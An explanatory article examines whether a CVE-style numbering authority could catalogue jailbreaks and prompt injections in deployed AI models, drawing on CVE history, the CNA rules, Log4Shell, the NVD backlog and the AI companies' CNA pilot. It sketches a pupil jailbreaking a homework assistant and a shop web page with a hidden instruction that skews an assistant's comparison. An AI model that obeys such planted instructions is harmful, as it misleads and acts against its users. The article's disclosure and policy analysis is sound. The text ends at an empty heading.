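# Could a CVE-style numbering authority catalogue jailbreaks and other vulnerabilities in deployed AI models?

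## What are a vulnerability number, a jailbreak and a deployed model?

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program keeps a public list of security flaws in software and hardware. Each flaw on the list has a number, a short description and at least one link to an outside page. Heartbleed, which made the news in 2014 as a flaw in a widely used encryption library, is CVE-2014-0160. Software makers, security staff and governments use the numbers to make sure they are talking about the same flaw.

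Companies that offer AI models now receive reports of another kind of flaw, the jailbreak, which is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. The people who find jailbreaks and the people who fix them also need a way to refer to them, and one idea is to copy CVE. Whether this would work depends on what CVE's designers wanted its numbers to do, and on what a jailbreak is a flaw in.

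### Why CVE began

In the late 1990s the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that gives the US government technical support, was trying to secure its own network. It used scanners, which probe computers for known weaknesses, and intrusion detection systems, which watch for signs of attack. These tools came from many vendors, and each product had its own database of flaws and its own names for them.

*Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, by two MITRE employees (Mann and Christey, 1999), illustrated the problem with a 1991 flaw in NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. Outsiders could guess the identifiers that NFS assigned to files and so gain access to them. One database listed the flaw as "nfs-guess", a scanner listed it as "NFS file handle guessing check", and CERT, a centre that publishes security warnings, covered it with other flaws in an advisory called "SunOS NFS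 Jumbo and fsirand Patches". Someone had to read the descriptions and know the subject to discover that all three covered the same flaw. The scanner had 13 checks related to NFS, two databases returned 20 and 4 entries, and CERT had 6 relevant advisories, so nobody could tell how many NFS flaws there were or which product covered the most.

A single flaw could have more than three names. *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative* (Martin, Christey and Baker) lists the names that twelve organisations used in 1998 for one well-known flaw in "phf", a phone-book program that ran on web servers. One mailing list had filed it under "fun and games for the whole family", and no two of the names matched.

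A company could draw up a table matching the entries of one database to those of another, but it would need a table for every pair. For n databases that makes n(n − 1)/2 tables, or 66 for the twelve organisations above. If everyone instead matches their entries to one shared list, they need only n tables, or twelve in this case. Mann and Christey proposed such a list, intending it only as a "logical bridge" between databases.

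They deliberately kept the list minimal, and an entry needed only a unique name and enough description to tell the flaw apart from the others. They argued that any further field would give the community something else to disagree about, and they doubted that people could agree even on how to record the affected operating system. They also didn't want to wait for a proper classification of flaws. They compared the list to one in chemistry, where Lavoisier and colleagues listed the 33 known elements in 1787. That list was useful even though Mendeleev didn't arrange the elements in his table until more than eighty years later.

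Mann and Christey admitted that this approach lost some precision. The CERT advisory above covered the file-guessing flaw and several others, so it could not correspond to just one entry on the list. They suggested recording that one item "subsumes" another, or that two items overlap. They also had to decide how finely to divide flaws. They chose a level more specific than a general type of error but less specific than each individual fault in each program, mostly because existing security tools already worked at about that level.

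A companion paper, *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (Baker, Christey and colleagues, September 1999), gives a sample entry. Its name is CVE-1999-0003, and its whole description is "Execute commands as root via buffer overflow in ToolTalk database server", followed by the name of the program file. A specialist can tell from this which flaw it is, but an administrator who has to repair a machine learns very little. Baker and colleagues acknowledged this and said administrators would have to go to fuller databases. They also warned readers not to take the number as a sign of how severe a flaw was.

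The list opened to the public in September 1999 with 321 entries, according to the CVE Program's *History*. *CVE* (Rijo, 2026) puts the present total at more than 300,000. A search of OpenCVE, a tool for browsing the records, returned 381,666 in late August 2026, though that figure may include numbers the programme has withdrawn.

Most of the recent growth in CVE records came in 2026. *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, lists 3,009 new records for November 2025 and 17,223 for November 2026. The monthly counts add up to about 47,800 for 2025 and about 109,000 for 2026 up to 5 December. As late as September, a forecast reported in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) put the total for all of 2026 at 96,000, a figure the count passed in November. Epoch AI notes that the jump coincided with Anthropic's announcement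 in April of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic said could find software flaws on its own. But the count also depends on what people choose to number. After the Linux project gained the right to assign CVE numbers in February 2024, it began assigning them to thousands of bug fixes, which pushed up the totals for 2024 and 2025.

The division of work still reflects the thin record of 1999. More than 530 organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), assign the numbers and write the short descriptions. Most are software makers dealing with flaws in their own products. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards institute NIST, copies the records and adds structured data to some of them: a severity score, a type of weakness, and product names in a form that a scanner can match against installed software. The record links to outside pages, such as the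 maker's security notice, which usually give the full account of the flaw, including the affected settings and the repair. A CVE record is therefore like an index entry, and someone who reads only the record will often not know what to do about the flaw.

### What a deployed AI model consists of

A record for ordinary software names a product and usually a range of versions, and anyone with a copy can check which version they have. An AI model in public use is harder to identify, because several things come between a person's question and the answer they see.

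Strictly, the model is its weights, the numbers (often many billions) that are set in training and used to calculate each output. The provider usually places a system prompt before the user's words, which may give the assistant a name and a tone and tell it which subjects to avoid. A business that builds its own product on the model, called an operator, normally writes a system prompt too. The assistant may also have tools, such as web search, a place to run code or access to the user's email. People may reach the same weights through a website, a phone app, a programming interface for developers or an operator's product, and the system prompt and the checks can differ between them.

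Many providers also run safeguard classifiers, separate AI systems that check a model's inputs or outputs and block what they judge harmful. In a post about the cybersecurity safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says its classifiers sort requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as writing ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. The classifiers also block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin". It can widen or narrow the margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It describes the classifiers as one layer of protection alongside access limits, safety training of the model and monitoring after the fact, and says they may change in response to feedback.

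How much of a deployed model can change without the user noticing depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can alter it without users installing anything. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer can't update or recall downloaded copies.

| Part | Hosted model | Open-weight copy on one's own computer |
|---|---|---|
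| Weights | The provider can replace them under the same product name | They stay fixed unless the person running the copy alters them |
| System prompt | The provider or operator can rewrite it at any time, often out of the user's sight | The person running the copy writes it, or does without one |
| Safeguard classifiers | The provider can retrain them, or make them stricter or looser | None, unless the person running the copy adds one |
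| Tools | The provider or operator can add, restrict or remove them | The person running the copy connects them |
| Access route | The provider decides who gets in, and on what terms | Anyone with the files and a powerful enough computer can run the model |

The two categories overlap, since a company can host an open-weight model for its customers and add its own system prompt and classifiers. Some changes to hosted models are public. Providers announce new models, Anthropic publishes its system prompts, and some providers let developers request a dated version of a model. But a dated version fixes the weights at most. If the provider changes a classifier's safety margin, a request that used to go through may fail, even though the weights, the product name and the user's wording are unchanged.

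### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Suppose a school gives its pupils a homework assistant whose system prompt forbids it to give finished answers. A pupil asks for the answers to an exercise and is refused. If the pupil then gets the answers by placing the same request in an invented situation that the designers had not thought of, the pupil has jailbroken the assistant. The school or its supplier could respond by rewording the system prompt, adding a classifier that spots finished answers, or moving to a model with better training. Any of these might stop the trick, and the pupil would see the same refusal whichever was used.

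What counts as a jailbreak depends on what the developer or operator meant to prevent. If the school had allowed finished answers, the pupil's second request would have been ordinary use. According to its post, Anthropic does not try to stop people from getting its Claude models to reveal their system prompts, so it leaves techniques for doing this out of its scheme for rating jailbreaks. Another provider might treat its system prompt as confidential and count the same technique as a jailbreak. Anthropic also writes that some jailbreaks unlock only minor undesirable behaviour, while others open up a wide range of harmful outputs.

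In a prompt injection, an attacker other than the user places instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. Suppose a person asks an assistant to compare garden sheds using several shops' websites. One shop has hidden an instruction in its page for any AI system to rank that shop's sheds first. The assistant does so, and the customer gets a slanted comparison without knowing about the hidden instruction. If the assistant can also send email or make purchases, a hidden instruction could make it send messages or buy things the customer didn't want.

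Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against limits set by the developer or operator, and any victim is usually someone outside the conversation, such as the owner of a computer that the user goes on to attack. In a prompt injection, the user is generally the victim and has done nothing unusual. This affects who would want a warning. A business whose assistant reads customers' email would want to hear about a new prompt injection, as it would about a hole in its mail server. With a jailbreak of a hosted model, it is mostly the provider who can act, and people disagree about whether a jailbreak is a security vulnerability at all.

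Jailbreaks and prompt injections can overlap. A planted instruction may use a jailbreak to get past the model's training, and some security writers call any input that overrides a system prompt a "prompt injection", even if the user typed it. By that definition, the pupil's trick would also be a prompt injection. This inconsistent naming is a milder form of the problem MITRE found among scanners in 1998.

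Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds any of these flaws reports it privately to those who can fix it and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) list such a waiting period among the common elements of disclosure policies, though the programme does not require any particular policy. Anthropic has opened a similar private channel for reporting possible cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5.

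### A fixed name for a moving target

CVE's designers did have trouble with systems that changed or differed from one another. Mann and Christey had hoped to record exactly which operating systems each flaw affected and match that against MITRE's own machines. They gave up for the time being, partly because the machines changed too often for them to know what each one was running. Martin and colleagues also found insecure configurations hard to name, because they depend on the particular system and people can describe them at several levels of detail. In 2000 ten organisations sent MITRE about 8,400 older entries from their databases. MITRE later set aside 1,100 of them for further study, many of which described such configurations.

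Most software flaws can keep a fixed number because a given version of a program is the same wherever it is installed and doesn't change over time. A number that MITRE assigned to a flaw in 1999 still identifies the same flaw today. This is roughly true of jailbreaks of open-weight models too, at least for people who run the original files unaltered. But a jailbreak of a hosted model worked on a particular combination of weights, system prompt and classifiers, on a certain day and through a certain access route, and the provider may since have changed any of these while keeping the product's name. One product name can therefore cover a series of different systems, whereas the problem MITRE faced was that one flaw had many names.

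## How does a software flaw get a CVE number?

Log4j 2 is a free library that many Java programs use to record what they have done in logs. Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud's security team discovered that anyone who could get certain text into those logs could make the computer run code of their choosing. The flaw, nicknamed Log4Shell, has the number CVE-2021-44228.

The Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, is a CNA, so it could number the flaw itself. The CVE Program's record, *Apache Log4j2 JNDI features do not protect against attacker controlled LDAP* (2021), shows that Apache reserved the number on 26 November 2021 and published the details on 10 December. During those two weeks, the public list didn't explain what the number stood for. On the day Apache published the details, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added Log4Shell to its catalogue of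 flaws that attackers already exploit.

### The Log4Shell record

Apache's five-sentence description begins with the affected versions and the feature at fault, Log4j's use of JNDI, a Java facility for fetching things by name from elsewhere on a network. It then states that an attacker "who can control log messages or log message parameters" can run code loaded from their own server if a setting called message lookup substitution is on. The rest covers the versions in which Apache turned the feature off and later removed it, and the sister projects that don't have the flaw.

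Apache has revised this text. Arch Linux's *CVE-2021-44228* (2021) preserves a copy from 12 December, which lists the affected versions as 2.14.1 and earlier. The current description extends the range "through 2.15.0" and excludes three security releases from that range. Apache last changed its part of the record in April 2023, and the CVE number has stayed the same throughout.

A separate field gives the versions in a form that software can read. It lists the points at which the status changes:

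| From version | Status |
|---|---|
| 2.0-beta9 | Affected |
| 2.3.1 | Unaffected |
| 2.4 | Affected |
| 2.12.2 | Unaffected |
| 2.13.0 | Affected |
| 2.15.0 | Unaffected |

The status switches between affected and unaffected because Apache also fixed some older release lines of the library. But the field marks version 2.15.0 as unaffected while the description includes it among the affected versions, so a scanner that relies on the field will pass it.

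The record also has 53 links, including three to the same Cisco notice. Many go to security notices from companies whose products contain Log4j, such as Oracle, Siemens and Intel. Others go to mailing lists, a CISA list of affected software and, judging by their titles, attack tools. Apache rated the severity only as "critical". CISA later added its own block with a CVSS score of 10 out of 10, and the NVD keeps further additions in its own copy of the record.

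### What the programme counts as a vulnerability

Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's CNA Operational Rules took effect on 25 August 2026. In these rules, "must" means that something is required, "should" that it is recommended and "may" that it is optional. Changes to the rules don't apply to older records, so nobody has to update the Log4Shell record to comply with them.

The definition of a vulnerability has two parts. The first is "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product that can be exploited", with harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second is any group of conditions or behaviours that lets someone break a security policy, whether that policy is stated or only implied. The parts are joined only by a semicolon, so it is unclear whether a flaw has to meet both. A later rule suggests that either is enough, because it lists a violation of security policy as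 one example of a security impact. Log4Shell qualifies either way, because it lets an attacker run code on a computer and so read, change or delete what is on it.

Several further rules deal with borderline cases:

- If the supplier of a product decides that it has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree.
- An insecure default setting should count. A well-documented change that an authorised user makes to the settings should not.
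- A physical attack should count only if the product has a feature, claim or policy meant to resist it.
- Flooding a service with traffic should not count, although a failure to include common defences against flooding may.
- A change in the world can create a vulnerability. Faster computers, for example, have made some old encryption methods unsafe.

The CVE Program changed its rule on bypassing detection systems in August. In version 4.0 of the rules, from 2024, it advised CNAs not to count such bypasses as vulnerabilities unless, for example, the product was explicitly claimed to detect a specific pattern and failed to. It now advises against counting a bypass of any "inherently imperfect" technique for detecting or blocking attacks, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. Safeguard classifiers are also imperfect detectors,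 so this wording will matter to anyone who wants a CVE number for a jailbreak.

CNAs must not decide a case solely on the type of technology, and this rule mentions artificial intelligence by name. If a CNA still can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign a number so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. If a consensus then forms about such issues, the programme must consider changing its rules.

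Before numbering a flaw, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) should have reasonable evidence of it. The flaw must fall within the CNA's scope, and someone must have made it public or be expected to. The CNA can assign a number whether or not a fix exists. CNAs should not number flaws in products that were never publicly available, and must not number flaws that someone deliberately built in for teaching or research.

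### Who gets to assign it

Each CNA has a published scope, which for a supplier may be just its own products. Roots train and supervise groups of CNAs. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, is the Root for European organisations within its scope. It has announced that it trained four new CNAs and that seven existing ones moved to it from MITRE. Roots answer to Top-Level Roots, which report to the CVE Board. Semgrep's *The CVE program’s new rules* lists CISA and MITRE as the Top-Level Roots. The Board approves the rules and can remove a CNA that seriously or repeatedly breaks them.

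Anyone who wants a CVE number must first ask the CNA with the most appropriate scope. This is often the product's supplier, as Apache was for Log4Shell, so the supplier gets to judge flaws in its own product first.

If the flaw is already public, the CVE Program gives that CNA 72 hours. If the CNA declines, doesn't reply or has announced in advance that it won't assign a number, a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root finds one, it must direct another CNA to assign a number within a further 72 hours.

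When a CNA refuses to number a flaw that is still private, the next step depends on its reason. If the CNA says there is no vulnerability, the requester must use the dispute process. If it accepts that there is one but chooses not to number it, another CNA with a suitable scope can do so. Since August, CNAs have also had to offer a way to request a number without agreeing to terms that restrict assignment or publication. A company that accepts reports only under a secrecy agreement would lose its right of first refusal.

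Flaws that no other CNA covers go to a CNA of last resort, which must follow the same rules as other CNAs but may do less for each case. For example, it need not notify a supplier that is not a CNA or publish an advisory. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, CISA's Daniel Larson said that AI tools were making this job harder. They find flaws in abandoned projects and in components with no obvious owner, and the reports are often incomplete. The CNA of last resort depends on suppliers to check the reports, but many suppliers are overloaded themselves. It may also have to hand over a record if the right owner is found later. In August, Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that CISA's response team had 360 to 400 cases open at a time.

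Two CNAs can also claim the same flaw, for instance when two groups of researchers find it independently. They should settle it between themselves, and if they can't, the lowest-level body that oversees both decides. CVE Board minutes describe a trial of a "claiming dibs" protocol, in which a CNA signals that it intends to assign a number, particularly for high-profile flaws.

### Reserved, published, rejected and disputed

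A reserved number belongs to a CNA but doesn't yet have a public record, though people may already be using it. VulDB, a vulnerability database that is itself a CNA, tells requesters on its page *CVE Numbering Authority* to use their number as soon as they receive it, even though the details may take several hours to appear on the official site. The year in the number can be the year of reservation, disclosure or publication, so it doesn't reliably date the flaw.

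The CVE Program requires a CNA to publish a record within 72 hours of making its CVE number public, and recommends doing so within 24. If the CNA misses the deadline, its Root may have a CNA of last resort publish the record instead. After publication, the CNA should correct important errors and add new information, such as a fix, though it may weigh the work an update takes against the record's age.

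A CNA must reject any number it never uses. It may also reject a published record, for instance because there was no vulnerability after all or two records covered the same flaw. It must explain why.

A published record marked "disputed" stays in the list. Anyone may challenge the finding that a flaw exists, the assignment of the number or the content of the record. If the CNA or the programme's secretariat marks the record as disputed, it must explain why in the record. Programme members that display the record must show both the label and the explanation. A supplier and a researcher can therefore use the same number for something even if they disagree about whether it is a flaw.

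### When two findings get one number

The main test is whether the flaws are "Independently Fixable", meaning a developer could repair one and leave the other in place. If they are, each should get its own number. If the CNA can't tell, it should give them a single number.

Suppose a tester reports five findings in a photo-album program:

1. On the website, a visitor can overwrite other people's photos by giving an upload a misleading file name.
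2. The same trick works in the phone app, which passes uploads to the same code.
3. The search box shows private albums to strangers.
4. A huge photo makes the program miscalculate how much memory it needs.
5. Because of that miscalculation, and only then, the program writes data outside the memory it has set aside.

The tester's five findings become three CVE records. The first two share one number because a single fix to their common code removes both. The search box flaw needs a separate fix, so it gets a second number. The last two share a third because the CVE Program treats conditions that depend on each other as a single vulnerability.

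If another company has copied the upload code into its own product, that product shares the first number. If a third company made the same mistake in code it wrote itself, its flaw gets a new number. When the CNA doesn't know whether two products share the faulty code, it should assign separate numbers, but when it doesn't know whether two flaws can be fixed independently, it assigns a single number.

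The rule is different for a flaw in a shared specification. If the specification can be implemented safely, each known faulty implementation gets its own number. If it can't, the CNA must use one number for all the faulty implementations.

When a fix is incomplete, the CNA decides whether to assign a new number or keep the old one. For example, an unsigned web page, *CVE-2021-44228*, lists Log4j 2.15.0 as only a partial fix for the Log4Shell flaw. The remaining weakness became CVE-2021-45046, which version 2.16.0 fixed. Two later flaws in the library also got their own numbers, as did one in the older Log4j 1.2. But the many products that contained the same faulty Log4j code all share CVE-2021-44228. An administrator who addressed only that number and stopped at version 2.15.0 would still have had a vulnerable system.

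This test would be harder to apply to jailbreaks. The school in the earlier example had several ways to stop its pupil's trick, and each would probably stop a different set of other tricks. Whether two jailbreaks can be repaired independently, and therefore how many records they get, would depend on which repair the school chose.

### What a record must contain

The CVE Program requires little more than it did in 1999. The table compares the main requirements with what Apache supplied for Log4Shell.

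| Content | Status under the current rules | Log4Shell |
|---|---|---|
| At least one product, marked "affected" or "unknown" | Required | Apache Log4j2, with version ranges |
| Type or cause of the flaw | Required, but a CNA that can't determine it yet may add it later | Three CWE types, including "Improper Input Validation" |
| Description in English | Required | Five sentences |
| At least one public link | Required | 53 links |
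| Special labels, such as those for products that exist only as hosted services | Required where they apply | None |
| Repaired versions | Recommended | In the description and the version field |
| Component or function at fault | Recommended, as far as needed to identify the flaw | The JNDI features of log4j-core |
| Severity | Optional | "critical" |
| Credit to the finder | Optional, and never in the description | Chen Zhaojun, in a separate field |

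A CNA can meet all the requirements without explaining how to reproduce the flaw or how to repair it.

The description has to summarise the vulnerability and must not contradict the rest of the record. The Log4Shell entry would break this rule today, because its description contradicts the rest of the record about version 2.15.0. The description must not contain advertising, and it shouldn't identify a flaw only by how it differs from another record. A CNA may generate the text automatically from the other fields. The programme says the prose is "becoming less important" as more of the content moves into structured fields, though it still values the prose for telling similar flaws apart.

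At least one link in a CVE record must lead to a page about the specific vulnerability, with enough information to support the record. A link to the record itself doesn't count, and the page must be online by the time the record appears. Readers should be able to open the page without logging in, and if there are several pages, the CNA must include the most freely available one. CNAs should also consider how long the page will last, and could, for instance, send a copy to the Internet Archive. Someone who wanted to number a jailbreak under these rules would therefore need to publish an account of it elsewhere, either before the record appears or at the same time.

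### AI companies as numbering authorities

In 2026 the programme gave OpenAI and Anthropic temporary CNA status under a pilot, as Cybersecurity Dive reported in August. They can now assign CVE numbers to vulnerabilities that their models find in certain software. The pilot does not cover jailbreaks or other flaws in the AI models themselves.

The pilot exists because of the volume of candidate flaws. As of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic and these firms had reported 5,087 findings to the software's maintainers, who had patched 629. The findings had led to 733 advisories with CVE numbers or GitHub's equivalent.

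The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* gives suppliers priority over AI companies in deciding who numbers a flaw. An AI company may not number a flaw in a product whose supplier is already a CNA. If the product's security policy names another CNA, the AI company must work with that CNA unless its terms make this impossible. A supplier that is not a CNA can choose any CNA, and the AI company may assign a number itself only if nobody has done so after 72 hours.

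The pilot also requires more than an ordinary record does. The company must have reproducible evidence and have a human validate the finding. It must identify the product by a repository or download, give the affected versions in a usable form and complete the CWE classification. It should propose a fix where feasible, unless the maintainers have said they don't want one. It must not assign a number if the attack works only on installations that are unsupported or have no real importance for security. The programme also recommends recording the settings and login requirements on which an attack depends.

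Some of these demands address known weaknesses of AI tools. According to the CVE Program, Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University presented research at the July forum showing that language models are better at recognising vulnerable code than at choosing its exact CWE type. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned that AI-assisted reports can exaggerate severity, especially when someone asks a model for a score without having it work through the criteria. Under the pilot, severity should be validated "where practical".

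The programme will run the pilot for six months, then review its results, risks and workload and decide whether to continue, change or end it. OpenAI and Anthropic are gaining practice in writing CVE records, but for products that have a repository or download and a list of released versions, while jailbreaks often affect hosted models that have neither.

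## What does the National Vulnerability Database add to a short record?

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) copies each new CVE record within about an hour of publication. Until April 2026, NIST aimed to have an analyst then review every record and add the structured data that security tools need, a process it calls enrichment.

NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* describes how an analyst adds to a record. The analyst opens the links in the record, labels them, and searches the web for anything else about the flaw. They then pick a weakness type, give a severity score if nobody else has, and list the affected products. A second analyst checks the work before NIST releases it on the website and in data feeds.

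### Labels on the links

The labels sort the 53 links in the Log4Shell record, which include repairs, warnings and attack tools. An administrator can look for links labelled "Patch" or "Vendor Advisory". The "Exploit" label means that attack code is public.

The NVD's change history for Log4Shell shows that analysts first worked on the record on 13 December 2021, three days after Apache published it, and have often revised its labels since. They labelled a Microsoft post "Mitigation" on 16 December, later removed that label, then added "Patch" and finally "Vendor Advisory". Four pages on Packet Storm, a site that collects advisories and attack code, got the label "Exploit" only after May 2024, more than two years after analysts first labelled them. CISA's list of affected software is now labelled "Broken Link".

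### The type of weakness

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake, and NVD analysts choose from a subset of them. Apache had already supplied three types for Log4Shell. Recorded Future's page on the flaw also lists CWE-917, which covers programs that evaluate an attacker's text as an expression. That type isn't in Apache's record, so someone else must have added it.

heise online's *CVEs* explains that each CWE entry describes how such attacks work, their possible consequences and the usual defences. This mostly helps developers who want to avoid repeating a mistake, but researchers use the classifications too. The study of language models that Obinna Okeke presented at the July forum took its CWE types from NVD data, which Okeke acknowledged might contain errors.

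### The severity score

CISA gave Log4Shell a score of 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which uses fixed weights to turn a set of separate judgements into a number. The website vuln.today attributes the same judgements to the NVD.

| Question | Answer for Log4Shell | Weight in CVSS 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| How complex is the attack? | Low complexity | 0.77 |
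| What access does the attacker need first? | None | 0.85 |
| Does a user have to do something? | No | 0.85 |
| Does the harm spread beyond the faulty component? | Yes | Multiplies the total by 1.08 |
| How much harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability? | High for all three | 0.56 each |

Multiplying the first four weights together, and then by 8.22, gives an exploitability of 3.9. The three harm weights combine to 1 − (1 − 0.56)³, or about 0.915, which a further formula converts to an impact of 6.0. Exploitability and impact add up to 9.9. The factor of 1.08 raises the total to 10.7, which CVSS caps at 10. If the scorer had decided that the harm stayed within the faulty component, Log4Shell would have scored 9.8.

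Security teams use the score to decide what to repair first. CISA adds a second, non-numerical assessment for the same purpose. In the CVE Program's record for Log4Shell, this assessment lists exploitation as "active", the attack as automatable and the technical impact as "total".

### The names of affected products

A scanner must determine whether a flaw affects anything installed on a particular network. Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) gives each product a name in a fixed format. The name for one early version of Log4j begins `cpe:2.3:a:apache:log4j:2.0:beta9`, where "a" stands for application and the fields after it give the maker, product, version and update. The analyst combines these names into a statement of what is vulnerable. The statement can include conditions, such as a Cisco operating system running on a particular Cisco device.

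The first statement for Log4Shell covered Log4j from 2.0-beta9 up to, but not including, 2.15.0. Three days later an analyst removed the repaired version 2.12.2 and added products from Cisco, Siemens, Intel, NetApp and others that contained the library. By mid-March 2022 analysts had also removed version 2.3.1. The NVD added Apple's programming tool Xcode to the list only after May 2024, although Apple's notice about it dates from March 2022. Before Xcode was added, a scanner that relied on the NVD's list would not have connected it with Log4Shell.

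NIST combines CVE numbers and CPE names in tools that check whether systems meet federal security requirements. *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026), a post on the blog of the disclosure project disclose.io, says that security assessments of cloud services, scans for companies that take card payments, and procurement checklists also use NVD data. If the NVD lacks data on a flaw, a customer's scanner may therefore miss it or show it as unresolved after the supplier has fixed it.

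### What the analyst has to work from

NVD analysts use only public material, namely the description, the linked pages and web search results. If none of these gives the affected versions or the conditions for an attack, the analyst has no sound basis for adding them. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) points out that suppliers, by contrast, can base their scores on unpublished information.

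Even people with the same material can interpret it differently. The Office of Inspector General had pairs of its own specialists score 69 flaws, and both members of a pair agreed on every judgement for only 8. NIST replied that its analysts get several months of training and that it double-checks all scores.

An analyst enriching a jailbreak record would face the same limit. If the linked page left out the prompt and the conditions under which it worked, the analyst could not find them in the record and would have to rely on the finder's claims to score the jailbreak.

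### How the backlog built up

Enrichment is slow because analysts do most of it by hand. The Office of Inspector General estimated that scoring severity and naming products took 80% of the analysts' time on each record, with naming products taking the most. Suppliers can submit the product names themselves as CPE statements, but even large companies often get the format wrong, and the analysts then have to redo them.

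Before 2024 the analysts, who are contractors, generally kept up. In February 2024 their contract lapsed and enrichment almost stopped. NIST had known since July 2022 that the contractor could not take part in the renewal, because a larger company had bought it and the contract was reserved for small businesses. NIST signed a new contract in May 2024, but didn't have a fully trained team until November.

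NIST publicly promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. That would have required processing about 6,200 records a month, but NIST has never processed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025. Urgent records were also delayed. The Office of Inspector General checked 226 flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting and found that NIST took more than one weekday to enrich 34% of them.

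CISA began its own enrichment programme in May 2024, which might have reduced NIST's workload. But the two agencies didn't coordinate, and the Office of Inspector General counted at least 21,000 cases in which both did the same task. CISA also stopped writing CPE statements in December 2024, partly because they took so long, which left NIST as the only government source of them.

The contract explains how the backlog began, but growth in submissions would have strained the system anyway. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but the CVE Program published about 47,800 that year, by Epoch AI's count.

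### The April 2026 rule

On 15 April 2026 NIST gave up trying to enrich every record. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST's Harold Booth told a conference that day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). NIST now gives priority to three groups:

- flaws in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers already exploit, which it aims to enrich within one business day of their addition to the catalogue
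- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software", as a 2021 presidential order defines it.

Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* lists the categories of critical software, which include operating systems, web browsers and backup software but not AI models. A CVE record for an AI product would therefore probably get routine enrichment only if the product fell into one of those categories, the federal government used it, or attackers were exploiting the flaw.

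All other new records still appear in the NVD, but with the label "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". NIST also moved the backlog of records from before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. It may enrich some of these later, using the same priorities, as resources allow. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record, though NIST sets no deadline for responding.

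NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one. If someone changes a record that NIST has already enriched, NIST will review it again only if it knows that the change affects the data it added. Under this policy, a product like Xcode could wait even longer to be added to the list.

### More records, and what they mean

The surge that followed has made the old aim even less realistic. In mid-2026, forecasters at FIRST, an association of security response teams, expected roughly 66,000 records for the year, over 46% more than they first forecast, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). The year's total passed 66,000 in September, by Epoch AI's monthly counts. The records for November 2026 alone equal about two-fifths of the number NIST enriched in all of 2025.

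| Severity | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 255 | 1,439 |
| High | 990 | 6,556 |
| Medium | 1,578 | 6,949 |
| Low | 126 | 786 |
| No score from the CNA or another contributor to the record | 60 | 1,493 |

Nearly 9% of new records came without a score in November 2026, up from 2% a year earlier (last row). Under the April rule, NIST no longer promises to supply the missing scores.

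Some of the growth could come from small or careless publishers, so Epoch AI (2026) looked separately at 21 large software makers and open-source projects. They published about 2,500 high- and critical-severity flaws in July 2026, compared with a monthly record of about 490 before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Epoch AI thinks AI has almost certainly made flaws easier to find, but notes that more people may also be looking for them. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* adds that the growth was accelerating before AI had much effect, and that some publishers' numbers have held steady or declined.

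At the CVE Program's 30 July forum on the use of AI to find vulnerabilities, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security gave a talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled". According to the program's notes, he argued that CVE is a naming system, so a longer list mostly means that more organisations are finding and documenting flaws. He said that only a small share of flaws need urgent action, and that he would rather measure how many are exploited and how many get repaired. Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence said that the number of published flaws was growing much faster than the number attackers use.

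Other participants gave reasons to worry about the volume. Saeed Abbasi of Qualys warned that a flaw that looks minor alone can become significant when combined with others, and said CVE records should show such links better. In the forum's survey, some respondents described getting ten times as many reports as before, missed repair deadlines and burnout. Chris Nims of Capital One questioned the value of sorting flaws by risk, since engineers can spend longer debating whether attackers could use a flaw than it would take to fix it.

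The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reports research finding that attackers had exploited 1.3% of AI-discovered flaws, the same rate as for other flaws. This supports Gamblin's point that most records are not urgent. But if the number of flaws doubles and the rate stays the same, the number of exploited flaws doubles too, and defenders would have to pick them out of a list twice as long with less help from the NVD.

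### NIST asks for advice

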